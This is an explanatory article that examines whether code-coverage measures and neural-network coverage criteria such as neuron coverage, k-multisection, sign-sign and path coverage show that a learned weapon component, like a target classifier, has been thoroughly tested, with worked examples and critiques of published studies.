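# Neuron and structural coverage as evidence that a learned weapon component has been thoroughly tested

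## What does code coverage show, and why does it not carry over to a neural network?

Code coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has run. Software engineers use it to find the parts their tests never ran, and aviation regulators expect it for critical airborne software. Since 2017, researchers have proposed similar measures for neural networks that count neurons instead of statements or branches of code.

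The proposals matter for weapons because a weapon may contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. One example is a network that sorts the objects in a camera image into tanks, lorries and civilian cars. Before a military accepts such a part, somebody has to judge whether it has been tested enough. Whether a figure such as "98% coverage" can settle that question depends first on what coverage shows about ordinary code.

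A test set is the collection of inputs that testers run through a component. A coverage criterion specifies the items the test set must exercise, and the coverage figure is the share of those items that it did exercise. Coverage is structural when the items are internal parts of the program or network, rather than its inputs or requirements.

### Covering one line of code

In code, a simple weapon rule such as "release if authorised AND target confirmed" is a single decision with two conditions, each either true or false.

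Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run at least once. A single test in which both of the rule's conditions are true runs the whole rule and gives 100% coverage. If the programmer had typed OR instead of AND, the weapon would still pass that test, and coverage would still be 100%.

Decision coverage, which many programmers call branch coverage, requires every decision to come out true in some test and false in another. Two tests are enough here, one with both conditions true and one with authorisation missing but the target still confirmed. These tests would expose the mistyped OR, but not a program that left out the confirmation check.

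Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap by requiring tests to show that each condition changes the outcome on its own. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives n + 1 tests as the usual minimum for a decision with n conditions. The release rule has two conditions, so it needs the three tests in the first three rows below: both conditions true, then each one false alone.

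| Authorised | Target confirmed | Correct rule (AND) | Confirmation check missing | OR in place of AND | "Equals" in place of AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | release | release | release | release |
| false | true | hold | hold | release (wrong) | hold |
| true | false | hold | release (wrong) | release (wrong) | hold |
| false | false | hold | hold | hold | release (wrong) |

The three tests catch the missing check and the OR, but not the fault in the last column, where the code releases the weapon whenever the two conditions have the same value, including when both are false. That code passes all three tests with 100% MC/DC. The mistake is contrived, but it shows that even a one-line program can have a dangerous fault after full coverage by the strictest measure in common regulatory use.

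Running every combination would catch it. With two conditions, that takes only one more test than MC/DC. With n conditions, it takes 2ⁿ tests, so 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC can be satisfied with 37 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues tabulate roughly 20,000 logical expressions from five airborne units. Only two had 36 or more conditions, and more than 16,000 had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage.

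### What aviation uses coverage for

DO-178C is the guidance that makers of airliner software follow to get it approved. A joint committee of two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, finished it in 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013 (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft.

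The amount of structural coverage rises with the level. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, sets out the scale: none at Level D, statement coverage at Level C, decision coverage at Level B, and MC/DC at Level A, the most critical. (Level E carries no objectives at all.)

Engineers write the tests from the requirements, the list of things the software must do. They measure which code the tests ran only after checking that the tests cover the requirements. People often describe this as a duty to "do MC/DC testing", which Holloway calls either loose language or ignorance. A study sponsored by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the purpose as measuring objectively how complete the requirements-based tests are. "Complete" here means complete with respect to the code, so faults may remain.

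When no test runs a line of code, the engineers investigate why. A test may be missing, or a requirement that nobody wrote down, or the code may do something nobody asked for. They are not allowed to write a test just to fit the unexecuted line. The official clarification that Hayhurst and colleagues quote explains that a tester who starts from the code tends to take whatever it outputs as the expected answer, and can never discover a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement.

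For Level A, the committee wanted full exploration of the logic but found it impractical, so it chose MC/DC, a hardware-testing technique that three aircraft programmes had tried. For the lower levels, Holloway found little rationale beyond the statement that the committee judged the coverage sufficient. The guidance also assumes that a separate safety process has already supplied every requirement needed for safety. If it has not, software that meets all its requirements may still be unsafe.

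### Does more coverage mean more faults found?

A test cannot find a bug in code it never runs, so very low coverage is bad news. Researchers disagree about the other direction.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, randomly drew 31,000 test sets from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. The sets had fixed sizes, from 3 to 3,000 tests. For faults they used mutants, which are copies of a program with one small defect deliberately added, such as a reversed branch condition. They scored each test set by the share of mutants it detected.

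When test-set size was ignored, coverage and score rose together, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means that both measures put the test sets in the same order) between 0.79 and 0.95. But a bigger test set covers more code and catches more mutants, so size might explain the correlation. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore compared only test sets of equal size. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to values between 0.46 and 0.85. Statement and decision coverage ranked the test sets almost identically, so the kind of coverage hardly mattered.

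Inozemtseva and Holmes also suggest that aviation's MC/DC requirement may add cost without adding quality, but their data are too limited to support this. Their strictest measure was a relative of MC/DC, and even the developers' full test sets scored only between 9% and 70% on it, whereas Level A software must reach 100%. They note that some earlier studies found a benefit only at very high coverage. Another weakness is that they assumed any mutant the developers' full test set missed was undetectable in principle, which removed 35% of the mutants in one program.

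Six years later, Holmes co-authored a paper that rejects the method. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that test-set size is not a confounder, or at least that nobody can infer one from a drop in correlation. Developers write tests to exercise the program's behaviour, not to reach a target number. If test sets grow because developers pursue coverage, then holding size fixed removes part of the effect of coverage along with any confounding.

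They add a statistical complaint. Suppose a pool holds N tests, of which K reveal a certain fault. A random set of n tests finds the fault with probability

$$p = 1 - \binom{N-K}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

For one real fault in their data, the pool held 6,068 tests (N), of which 23 (K) found the fault. A test set containing a tenth of the pool finds this fault 91% of the time. Because nearly every set succeeds, there is little variation to explain, and no measure could reach a correlation above about 0.56. A researcher who calls a correlation of 0.3 weak has ignored this limit. This complaint has less force against Inozemtseva and Holmes than against studies of single faults, because they scored each test set on thousands of mutants at once, but the argument about cause and effect does apply to them.

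Chen and colleagues tested this on 231 real faults in Java programs. Test sets built by adding a test only if it raised coverage found the faults more often than random sets of the same size. But when they removed tests from fault-finding sets while keeping coverage the same, the smaller sets were a good deal less likely to find the fault. Coverage therefore seems useful for choosing which test to add next, but not for judging whether the existing tests are good enough. These results are for ordinary code, where what coverage measures has at least some connection to what the program does.

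### One input runs the whole network

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and a neuron is a small sum: it multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds the results, and adds one more number, the bias. In the notation of Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, three of whom worked at the British defence laboratory Dstl, neuron l of layer k computes

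$$u_{k,l} = b_{k,l} + \sum_{h} w_{k-1,h,l}\, v_{k-1,h}, \qquad v_{k,l} = \max(0,\, u_{k,l}).$$

Here v is the neuron's output, also called its activation. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, the most popular of several options, replaces negative sums with zero. The last layer does not use it, and the network's answer is the label whose neuron has the largest sum. In a feed-forward network, values travel only from input to answer.

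Nobody picks the weights by hand. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time, so that the answers move closer to the right ones. The program that does the arithmetic stays the same from the first example to the last, and it is short:

```
for each hidden layer:
    for each neuron in it:
        u = bias + weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs
        if u < 0 then output = 0 else output = u
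best = minus infinity
for each neuron in the last layer:
    u = bias + weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs
    if u > best then best = u and label = this neuron
```

Sun and colleagues give weights for a toy network with two inputs, three neurons in each of the next two layers, and all biases set to zero. If we treat the second of those layers as the last, the input (0, 1) gives hidden sums of 1, −2 and 1, so the hidden neurons output 1, 0 and 1. The final sums are 3, −2 and 8, and the network picks the third label.

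A single input achieved 100% statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. Every statement ran, and every loop both repeated and ended. One hidden sum was negative and two were positive, so the ReLU test was both true and false during the run, as was the comparison with the best value so far. Each decision has only one condition, so decision coverage and MC/DC are the same here.

If we now change the weight from the third hidden neuron to the third final neuron from 9 to 1, the final sums become 3, −2 and 0, and the network picks the first label instead. The code is unchanged, and coverage is still 100%. A large untrained network with random weights would get about the same code coverage as a trained one. Sun and colleagues explain that the flow of control does not represent what the network learned in training. NIST, the US standards institute, writes that the structural measures used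 for avionics "do not apply to neural networks".

Real systems surround the network with ordinary software that loads images, handles errors and passes on results. Code coverage still works for that software, but it does not measure how thoroughly the learned behaviour has been tested.

Neuron coverage treats each neuron as if it were a branch and counts how many the tests switch on. But when an engineer finds an unexecuted line in the release rule, they can check the requirements to see what the line is for. They can't do this for a neuron that the tests never switch on, because no one wrote a requirement for any particular neuron.

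### Faults and right answers

A fault in ordinary software lies in particular lines of code, which a programmer can correct, for example by changing an OR to an AND. A neural network that mistakes a lorry for a tank has no such line. The cause may be mislabelled training images, too few snow scenes, or thousands of weights that are each slightly off. A single wrong answer may not count as a defect at all if the buyer agreed in advance to a certain error rate.

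Experiments therefore need a stand-in for faults. Some count wrong predictions, or groups of similar wrong predictions. Others seed defects in the network to make mutants. Sun and colleagues count adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. A coverage criterion that helps find one of these need not help find the others.

Counting any of them requires a test oracle, which is a source of correct answers for the test inputs. For the release rule, the requirement is the oracle because it specifies the correct result for all four rows of the table. For a camera image, the oracle is usually a person who labels the picture or a record of what was in front of the camera. Labels cost money, and people disagree about blurred shapes at long range. Adversarial examples are popular partly because they avoid most of this work. If two images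 look the same to a person and the network labels them differently, at least one of the network's labels is wrong.

Coverage can be measured without knowing the correct outputs. In the avionics clarification that Hayhurst and colleagues quote, however, code counts as exercised only if someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it. Counting active neurons involves no such comparison, so a tester can run ten thousand unlabelled images through a target classifier and get a high coverage figure that would be the same even if the classifier had got every image wrong.

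## How is neuron coverage calculated?

Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test switches on. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced it together with a tool that generates test inputs. Researchers took up the idea quickly, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on coverage-guided testing of neural networks.

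The tester picks a threshold t, and a neuron counts as covered if some test makes its output exceed t. For a test set T and a network whose neurons form the set N,

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists\, x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}.$$

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one". Pei and colleagues printed "for all" instead, which would count only the neurons that every test activates. Their explanation in words describes the "at least one" version, and *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses that version too, so the printed symbol is almost certainly a slip.

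In the toy network of Sun and colleagues from the previous section, the input (0, 1) gave hidden outputs of 1, 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0, it therefore covers two of the three hidden neurons, or 67%. The input (0, −1) gives hidden sums of −1, 2 and −1, which switches on only the middle neuron, so the two inputs together reach 100%. NC is therefore a little harder to satisfy than code coverage, which needed only one input. But the two inputs still reach 100% after the weight change that gave (0, 1) a different label, because that weight comes after the hidden neurons and doesn't affect their outputs.

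Pei and colleagues counted neurons because a neuron whose output is zero has no influence on later layers, and because each neuron tends to respond to its own feature of the input. They checked the second idea on LeNet-5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. About 84 of its neurons were active for a typical image. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 46. Different kinds of input therefore do activate different neurons, but this does not establish that activating a neuron once tests what it does. Pei and colleagues also concede that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular feature.

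### Four more criteria

In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) objected to using one threshold for every neuron. Some neurons have a high average output that barely varies, while others have a low average and vary a lot, so the same threshold means different things for each. Ma and colleagues instead ran the training data through the network and recorded the lowest and highest output of each neuron n, which they called low and high. On a test input, the neuron's output falls either inside this range, which they called the major function region, or outside it, in the corner-case region.

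Their k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} (\text{sections of } n \text{ that some test reaches})}{k\,|N|}.$$

Two other criteria deal with the corner cases. Let U be the set of neurons that at least one test pushes above their highest training output, and L the set that at least one test pushes below their lowest. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts both sets, and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) only the upper one:

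$$\mathrm{NBC}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2\,|N|}, \qquad \mathrm{SNAC}(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}.$$

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) ignores the training range and compares neurons with their neighbours. It counts the neurons that were among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. If top_k(x, i) is the set of the k most active neurons in layer i for input x, then

$$\mathrm{TKNC}(T,k) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{i} \mathrm{top}_k(x,i)\right|}{|N|}.$$

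Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the different combinations formed by the k most active neurons in every layer. The result is a count, not a percentage. On VGG-19, a large image classifier, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different patterns even with k set to 1, so for a network of that size the measure adds little information beyond the number of photographs.

### One set of tests, five answers

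Suppose a layer has three neurons, A, B and C, and each had outputs between 0 and 10 on the training data. A tester runs three inputs and records these outputs:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Test 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Test 3 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

With a threshold of 5 and no scaling, every neuron exceeds the threshold at least once, so NC is 100%.

For k-multisection coverage with k = 5, the sections are 0–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 and 8–10. Neuron A covers the first section with its output of 1 and the fourth with its output of 7, but its output of 11 is outside the range and isn't counted. B covers two sections, because its two outputs of 7 fall in the same one. C also covers two. Only A has an output above 10, and no neuron has an output below 0. B is the most active neuron in the first test and A is the most active in the other two, so C is never the most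 active.

| Criterion | Items to cover | Items covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 5 | 3 neurons | 3 | 100% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 3 neurons | 2 | 67% |
| k-multisection, k = 5 | 15 sections | 6 | 40% |
| Strong neuron activation | 3 upper ends | 1 | 33% |
| Neuron boundary | 6 ends | 1 | 17% |

The same three tests look complete by the first criterion and poor by the last. Some of the missing items may also be impossible to cover. If these are ReLU neurons, their outputs cannot fall below zero, which is already the bottom of the training range. No test could then reach three of the six ends, so boundary coverage could not exceed 50%. Ma and colleagues noticed that tests reached the lower ends less often than the upper ones in most of their experiments, and they suspected that ReLU was the cause.

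### Changing the settings

Each criterion has settings that the tester chooses. In the example, raising the NC threshold from 5 to 8 lowers coverage from 100% to 67%, because B never gets above 7. At a threshold of 10, coverage is 33%.

Scaling changes the result again. When hidden layers produce values in a different range from the final layer, Pei and colleagues rescale each layer to run from 0 to 1, separately for every input:

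$$\text{scaled output} = \frac{\text{out} - \min(\text{out})}{\max(\text{out}) - \min(\text{out})},$$

where the minimum and maximum are over all neurons in the layer. Test 1 then becomes (0, 1, 0.33), test 2 becomes (1, 0, 0) and test 3 becomes (1, 0, 0.5). With a threshold of 0.5, halfway up the new scale, NC is 67% instead of 100%, because C never exceeds 0.5. Neuron B's output was 7 in both the first and the third test, but scaling turns it into a 1 in the first and a 0 in the third. Ma and colleagues criticise the method for this reason, since the same scaled value means different things for different inputs. Scaling also guarantees that some neuron in each layer gets a 1 for every input (unless all the outputs are equal), so every input covers at least one neuron per layer, however weakly the layer responds.

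The number of sections per neuron matters even more. The three tests score 100% on k-multisection coverage with two sections per neuron, 40% with five, 20% with ten and 0.2% with a thousand. They reach six sections in every case, but the total number of sections grows. Since one test can reach at most one section per neuron, n tests can cover at most n/k of the sections, where k is the number of sections per neuron.

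Ma and colleagues ran into this limit with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 5,000 test images and 10,000 sections, so no result could exceed 50%. VGG-19 scored 13.5% and another classifier, ResNet-50, scored 22.8%. With 1,000 sections, the same images scored 32.2% and 43.0%. If each image were equally likely to land in any section, the expected coverage would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{n},$$

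which is 39% for 5,000 images and 10,000 sections. A low figure may therefore say more about the choice of k than about gaps in the tests.

Boundary coverage depends on where the tester sets the boundary. On LeNet-1, the smallest of the LeNet digit-recognition networks, Ma and colleagues measured 43.3% coverage when they used the exact training minimum and maximum as limits. Coverage fell to 8.7% when they moved both limits outwards by one standard deviation of the neuron's output. The exact limits are also sensitive to outliers, because a single unusual training image can set them.

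Top-k coverage rises with k, from 61.5% at k = 1 to 92.3% at k = 3 on LeNet-1. As *DeepGini* (2019) notes, a single test always covers exactly k neurons in each layer, so the criterion cannot distinguish between individual tests.

### What counts as a neuron

The denominator is the number of neurons, but researchers do not all count neurons the same way in convolutional layers, which most image networks use. In such a layer, a small filter, for instance 5 by 5 pixels, computes the same weighted sum at every position in the image, producing a grid of numbers called a feature map.

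The LeNet networks take images of 28 by 28 pixels as input. A 5-by-5 filter fits into such an image at 24 × 24 = 576 positions, so one filter produces 576 outputs, each a neuron as defined in the previous section. But Pei and colleagues count only 52 neurons in all of LeNet-1, so they must have treated each feature map as one neuron.

The tester then has to reduce the 576 outputs to one value. Suppose a small object in a corner of the picture produces an output of 10 at ten positions and zero everywhere else. The largest output is 10 and the average is about 0.17, so with a threshold of 0.5, the neuron counts as covered only if the tester uses the largest value. When a target classifier is tested on images of distant vehicles, this choice could determine much of the coverage figure.

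Testers also choose which layers to include. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) covers the same three LeNet designs as Pei and colleagues, but its percentages fit totals of 42, 138 and 258 neurons, while Pei and colleagues list 52, 148 and 268. Each total is lower by ten, the number of digits the networks classify, so the later count probably leaves out an output layer that the earlier one included.

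Output neurons are easy to cover. When outputs are scaled within each layer, an output neuron reaches the maximum value of 1 as soon as the network predicts its class once. Pei and colleagues report that all 10,000 test images together cover 57.7% of the neurons in LeNet-1, which is 30 of 52. If ten of those 30 are output neurons, coverage of the remaining neurons is 20 of 42, or 48%.

Leaving some layers out of the calculation can raise the coverage figure. When Pei and colleagues timed how long their tool took to reach 100% coverage, they excluded fully connected layers, where each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, because some neurons there were very hard to activate. The 100% therefore applies only to the remaining layers.

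### How fast does it fill up?

Critics of neuron coverage often argue that a handful of inputs is enough to maximize it. Sekhon and Fleming (2019) write in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* that 25 random inputs achieve close to 100% coverage, and they credit the experiment to Sun and colleagues. The networks classified images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Ma and colleagues describe the networks in that early work as small and fully connected, with at most five hidden layers and 400 neurons.

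The experiment may not show how quickly real images cover a network, which is what people cite it for. According to Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, Sun and colleagues picked 25 random test images and, whenever a neuron was not activated, sampled a value for it between 0 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0, any positive value counts as active, so the sampled values would cover nearly every neuron no matter what the images showed. Sun and colleagues make a looser claim in their introduction, that a few inputs from the training data can achieve 100% coverage.

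Sekhon and Fleming found that two inputs were enough to reach 100% neuron coverage on LeNet-1 with a threshold of 0, because most inputs activate all of its neurons. Both inputs came from Pei and colleagues' tool and were not random images.

Sekhon and Fleming also report that ten random inputs cover only 30.5% of neurons on average across the three LeNets, again with a threshold of 0. This is hard to reconcile with a network in which most inputs activate every neuron. The figure is exactly the average of the three that Pei and colleagues give for ten random inputs at a threshold of 0.75 (32.7%, 33.1% and 25.7%), so Sekhon and Fleming probably took it from there and gave the wrong threshold.

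At a threshold of 0.75, NC rises much more slowly. Across fifteen networks, Pei and colleagues never got above 34% with ten random inputs, and ImageNet classifiers reached only 0.3% to 1.5%. Even all 10,000 MNIST test images left the three LeNets at 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%. The ten random inputs did run every line of the code. This shows only that NC is harder to maximize than line coverage, and raising the threshold makes it harder still, but Pei and colleagues take it as proof that NC is the better measure of thorough testing.

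NC can also stop rising long before it reaches 100%. Usman and colleagues found that on LeNet-5, the first 1,000 of the 10,000 test images brought NC and top-k coverage to their highest values. K-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage kept rising, so Usman and colleagues suggest that these measures may be better indicators of test quality. K-multisection coverage rises slowly partly because covering a thousand sections takes at least a thousand tests.

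### Measurements with DNNCov

Usman and colleagues, two of whom worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, built a tool called DNNCov that calculates all these criteria in one run. They applied it to the three LeNets, to ResNet20, which sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, and to TinyTaxiNet. The last of these estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft has strayed from the runway's centre line. Each network ran its standard test set, 7,386 images for TinyTaxiNet and 10,000 for the others. Some of the results, in percent:

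| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 | 67.6 |
| NC, threshold 0.5 | 31.0 | 74.0 | 99.2 | 61.8 |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 23.8 | 67.1 | 14.0 | 52.9 |
| k-multisection, k = 10 | 95.0 | 90.7 | 98.8 | 62.4 |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 60.2 | 59.1 | 71.2 | 43.5 |
| Strong neuron activation | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Neuron boundary | 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 |

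Usman and colleagues suggest that developers could use such figures to choose between networks, preferring the one with high coverage on most criteria. This would be risky with NC because the ranking can change with the threshold. As the ResNet20 column shows, that network has the highest coverage of the four at a threshold of 0.5 and the lowest at 0.75.

TinyTaxiNet's low scores have two possible explanations, which the coverage figure alone cannot distinguish. Usman and colleagues think the test images, which come from a simulator, may not exercise the network well enough. However, the percentages are consistent with a total of 34 neurons, 11 of which never switched on in more than 7,000 images, and some of those 11 may be impossible to activate with any realistic image. Usman and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity for another network with one uncovered neuron, where they say either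 the tests are inadequate or the network does not need the neuron.

Tools can also calculate the same criterion differently. By Ma and colleagues' definition, increasing k never lowers top-k coverage, and any k greater than the number of neurons in the largest layer gives 100%. But for LeNet-1, which has a few dozen neurons, DNNCov reports top-k coverage of 88.6% for k = 10 and 1.0% for k = 1,000, so it must be calculating something else. The results would fit if it multiplied the denominator by k, as k-multisection coverage does.

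Ma and colleagues reported 43.3% boundary coverage on LeNet-1, while Usman and colleagues reported 0.9%. Both groups used the same network design and the same standard test images, but their copies of the network were trained separately, and their code may also differ. Coverage figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare reliably, even when the criterion has the same name.

Usman and colleagues also measured coverage on deliberately incomplete test sets. They built sets of 800 digit images, some with all ten digits and some with only one. For most criteria and settings, coverage was highest with all ten digits. NC with a threshold of 0 was 100% for every set, including those with only one digit. For a target classifier, the equivalent of a single-digit set would be one containing only tanks.

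## What do criteria based on groups of neurons or on the training data add?

Neuron coverage treats each neuron separately, which is partly why images of a single digit can bring it to 100%. Later criteria count pairs, combinations or paths of neurons, compare each test with the training data, or measure how widely neuron outputs spread. Each fixes some weakness of neuron coverage but usually requires more computation or more settings for the tester to choose.

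### Flipping one neuron at a time

Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC to neural networks in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which was partly funded by the British Ministry of Defence. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions, each of which must change the decision on its own. A neuron's sign is positive if its weighted sum is zero or more, and negative otherwise.

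Sign-sign (SS) coverage lists every pair consisting of a neuron i in one layer and a neuron j in the next. Two test inputs cover the pair if, between one input and the other,

- neuron i changes sign,
- every other neuron in i's layer keeps its sign, and
- neuron j changes sign.

Coverage is the share of neuron pairs that at least one pair of test inputs covers. Two layers of 100 neurons have 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs to cover, compared with 200 individual neurons under NC.

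Sun and colleagues demonstrate the rule on the toy network from the first section. The table gives the weighted sums for two inputs:

| Input | Hidden neuron 1 | Hidden neuron 2 | Hidden neuron 3 | Neuron 1 of the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |
| Sign | changes | stays | stays | changes |

The two inputs cover the pair formed by hidden neuron 1 and neuron 1 of the next layer. In this example, the first neuron does not independently affect the sign of the second, although Sun and colleagues take such a result as evidence that it does. Hidden neuron 2 kept its sign, but its output rose from 0 to 2, and its weight of −7 turns that rise into the −14 in the last column. If only hidden neuron 1 had changed, the sum would have been 0, which still counts as positive. SS coverage isolates causes less well than MC/DC because a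 neuron can keep its sign while its output changes by any amount, whereas a program condition that keeps its truth value has not changed at all.

Three companion criteria replace one or both sign changes with a large change in value. Value-sign coverage requires the next neuron to change sign while the earlier layer changes greatly in value without any sign changes. Sign-value coverage requires one neuron in the earlier layer to change sign and the next neuron to change greatly in value without changing sign. Value-value coverage requires large changes in both places and no sign changes. The tester has to decide what counts as large. Sun and colleagues required the next neuron's sum to grow at least twofold for sign-value coverage and fivefold for value-value coverage, and they describe these choices as empirical.

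SS coverage is stricter than NC. If a test set covers every pair, each neuron has flipped at least once and so was on for at least one test, which makes NC complete too. Sun and colleagues tried both measures on ten digit-recognition networks, starting with only the images of zeros and adding the other digits one at a time. The zeros alone took NC above 90%. SS coverage rose steadily with each new digit, which they read as a sign that it measures variety. But each digit also added roughly a thousand images, so some of the rise may be due to the size of the test set.

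Ordinary test images left SS coverage far from complete, so the researchers generated inputs to raise it. If we fix which neurons are on, a ReLU network becomes a linear formula, and a standard solver can search for the nearest input that flips the chosen pair. This method raised SS coverage to between 86.7% and 100% on the ten networks. Each call to the solver took less than a second, but the method needs a call for nearly every pair, and these networks had only a few hundred neurons. Two layers of 4,000 neurons each would have 16 million pairs.

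One shortcut is to test only the ten largest weights into each neuron, which cuts the 10,000 pairs in the earlier example to 1,000 and gave similar results. For VGG16, a large image classifier, Sun and colleagues replaced the solver with a heuristic search and sampled 2,000 pairs of neuron groups. Yuan, Pang and Wang left SS coverage out of their comparison of criteria in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) because they found it infeasible to compute for modern networks.

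Sun and colleagues also used SS coverage to compare two networks, one with 14,208 hidden neurons and one with 1,536. For the neurons they examined, generated tests reached 99.7% coverage on the larger network and 100% on the smaller. Adversarial examples made up 1.6% of the tests for the larger network and 7.6% for the smaller. A buyer who chose by coverage alone would therefore have picked the smaller, more fragile network.

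### Combinations within a layer

*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepCT, a tool that adapts a method for testing configurable software. Most faults in such software involve only a few settings at once, and trying every combination of all the settings would take too long, so testers try every combination of any two or three. DeepCT treats each neuron as a switch that is on when its output is above zero. For every group of t neurons in the same layer, it records which of the 2ᵗ on/off combinations the tests produced.

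Sparse coverage is the share of groups for which the tests produced all the settings. Dense coverage also gives credit for incomplete groups:

$$\text{dense coverage} = \frac{\text{settings produced, added up over all groups}}{2^t \times \text{number of groups}}.$$

Ma, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with four neurons and four tests:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
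| Test 1 | off | off | off | off |
| Test 2 | off | on | off | on |
| Test 3 | on | off | on | off |
| Test 4 | on | on | on | on |

The six possible pairs have 24 settings in total. Neurons 1 and 3 always agree, as do neurons 2 and 4, so each of these pairs shows only two of its four settings. Sparse coverage is 4/6, or 67%, and dense coverage is 20/24, or 83%. NC is 100%, which the fourth test alone would have achieved.

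DeepCT shows that some neurons always switch together in the tests. It doesn't show whether the tests are too narrow or whether no image could separate those neurons, for instance because they respond to the same edge.

The number of settings also grows quickly with group size. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs with 19,800 settings, and 161,700 groups of three with nearly 1.3 million settings. Guo and colleagues warn that the computation becomes heavy for large networks. Even on a digit-recognition network with 316 hidden neurons, Ma, Zhang and colleagues needed more than 13,000 generated tests to reach 98% sparse coverage of pairs.

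The argument for stopping at pairs or triples of neurons comes from experience with configurable software, but nobody has shown that a network's mistakes also depend on only two or three neurons. The DeepCT experiment does little to settle this, because it compares the tool with random changes to images only after removing the 266 of 1,000 starting images on which random changes had already exposed an error.

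### Paths through the network

A wrong answer emerges from many layers, so Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, count routes through the whole network. NPC stands for neuron path coverage. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each training image, a method called layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score of the winning label and works backwards. It divides the score among the neurons of each layer according to how much they contributed.
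2. In each layer, the neurons with the largest positive contributions form the image's critical path. A setting α determines what fraction of the score they must account for.
3. Within each class, a clustering algorithm sorts the training images' paths into k groups. It merges each group into one typical path, keeping the neurons that appear in more than a share β of the group.
4. A test image's path is compared, layer by layer, with the typical paths for the class the network predicted.

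The comparison uses the overlap between two sets of neurons. If s is the set in the test image's path and ŝ the set in the typical path, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{|s \cap \hat{s}|}{|s \cup \hat{s}|},$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Xie and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal buckets, and the tests cover a bucket when some overlap falls into it. With n classes, k typical paths per class and L layers, there are n × k × L × m buckets. A second version of NPC compares the neuron outputs along the path instead of the sets.

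NPC fixes the weakest point in the analogy with code, which is that NC gives no reason to think a newly activated neuron matters to the answer. On a digit classifier with α = 0.9, the critical paths contained on average 17.2% of the neurons in each layer. When Xie and colleagues set those neurons to zero, 97% of the predictions changed, and when they set all the others to zero, none did. The separation was much less clean for a version of VGG16 that classifies photographs, where the critical paths contained 65.9% of the neurons and setting the rest to zero still changed 13.2% of predictions.

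However, the coverage figure counts how many different degrees of overlap with a typical path the tests produce, and it is hard to see why a tester should want every degree. Many degrees are also impossible. In a layer of ten neurons, the overlap can take only 32 different values above zero, so at least 168 of the 200 buckets that Xie and colleagues use must stay empty. The tester must also choose α, β and k, for which Xie and colleagues tried 48 combinations of values. Finally, the calculation requires the network's weights, whereas most other criteria require only the neuron outputs.

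### How surprising is a test?

An increase in any of these measures doesn't show whether a particular test was worth running. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) score each input by how far its neuron outputs lie from those the network produced on its training data. They expect networks to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

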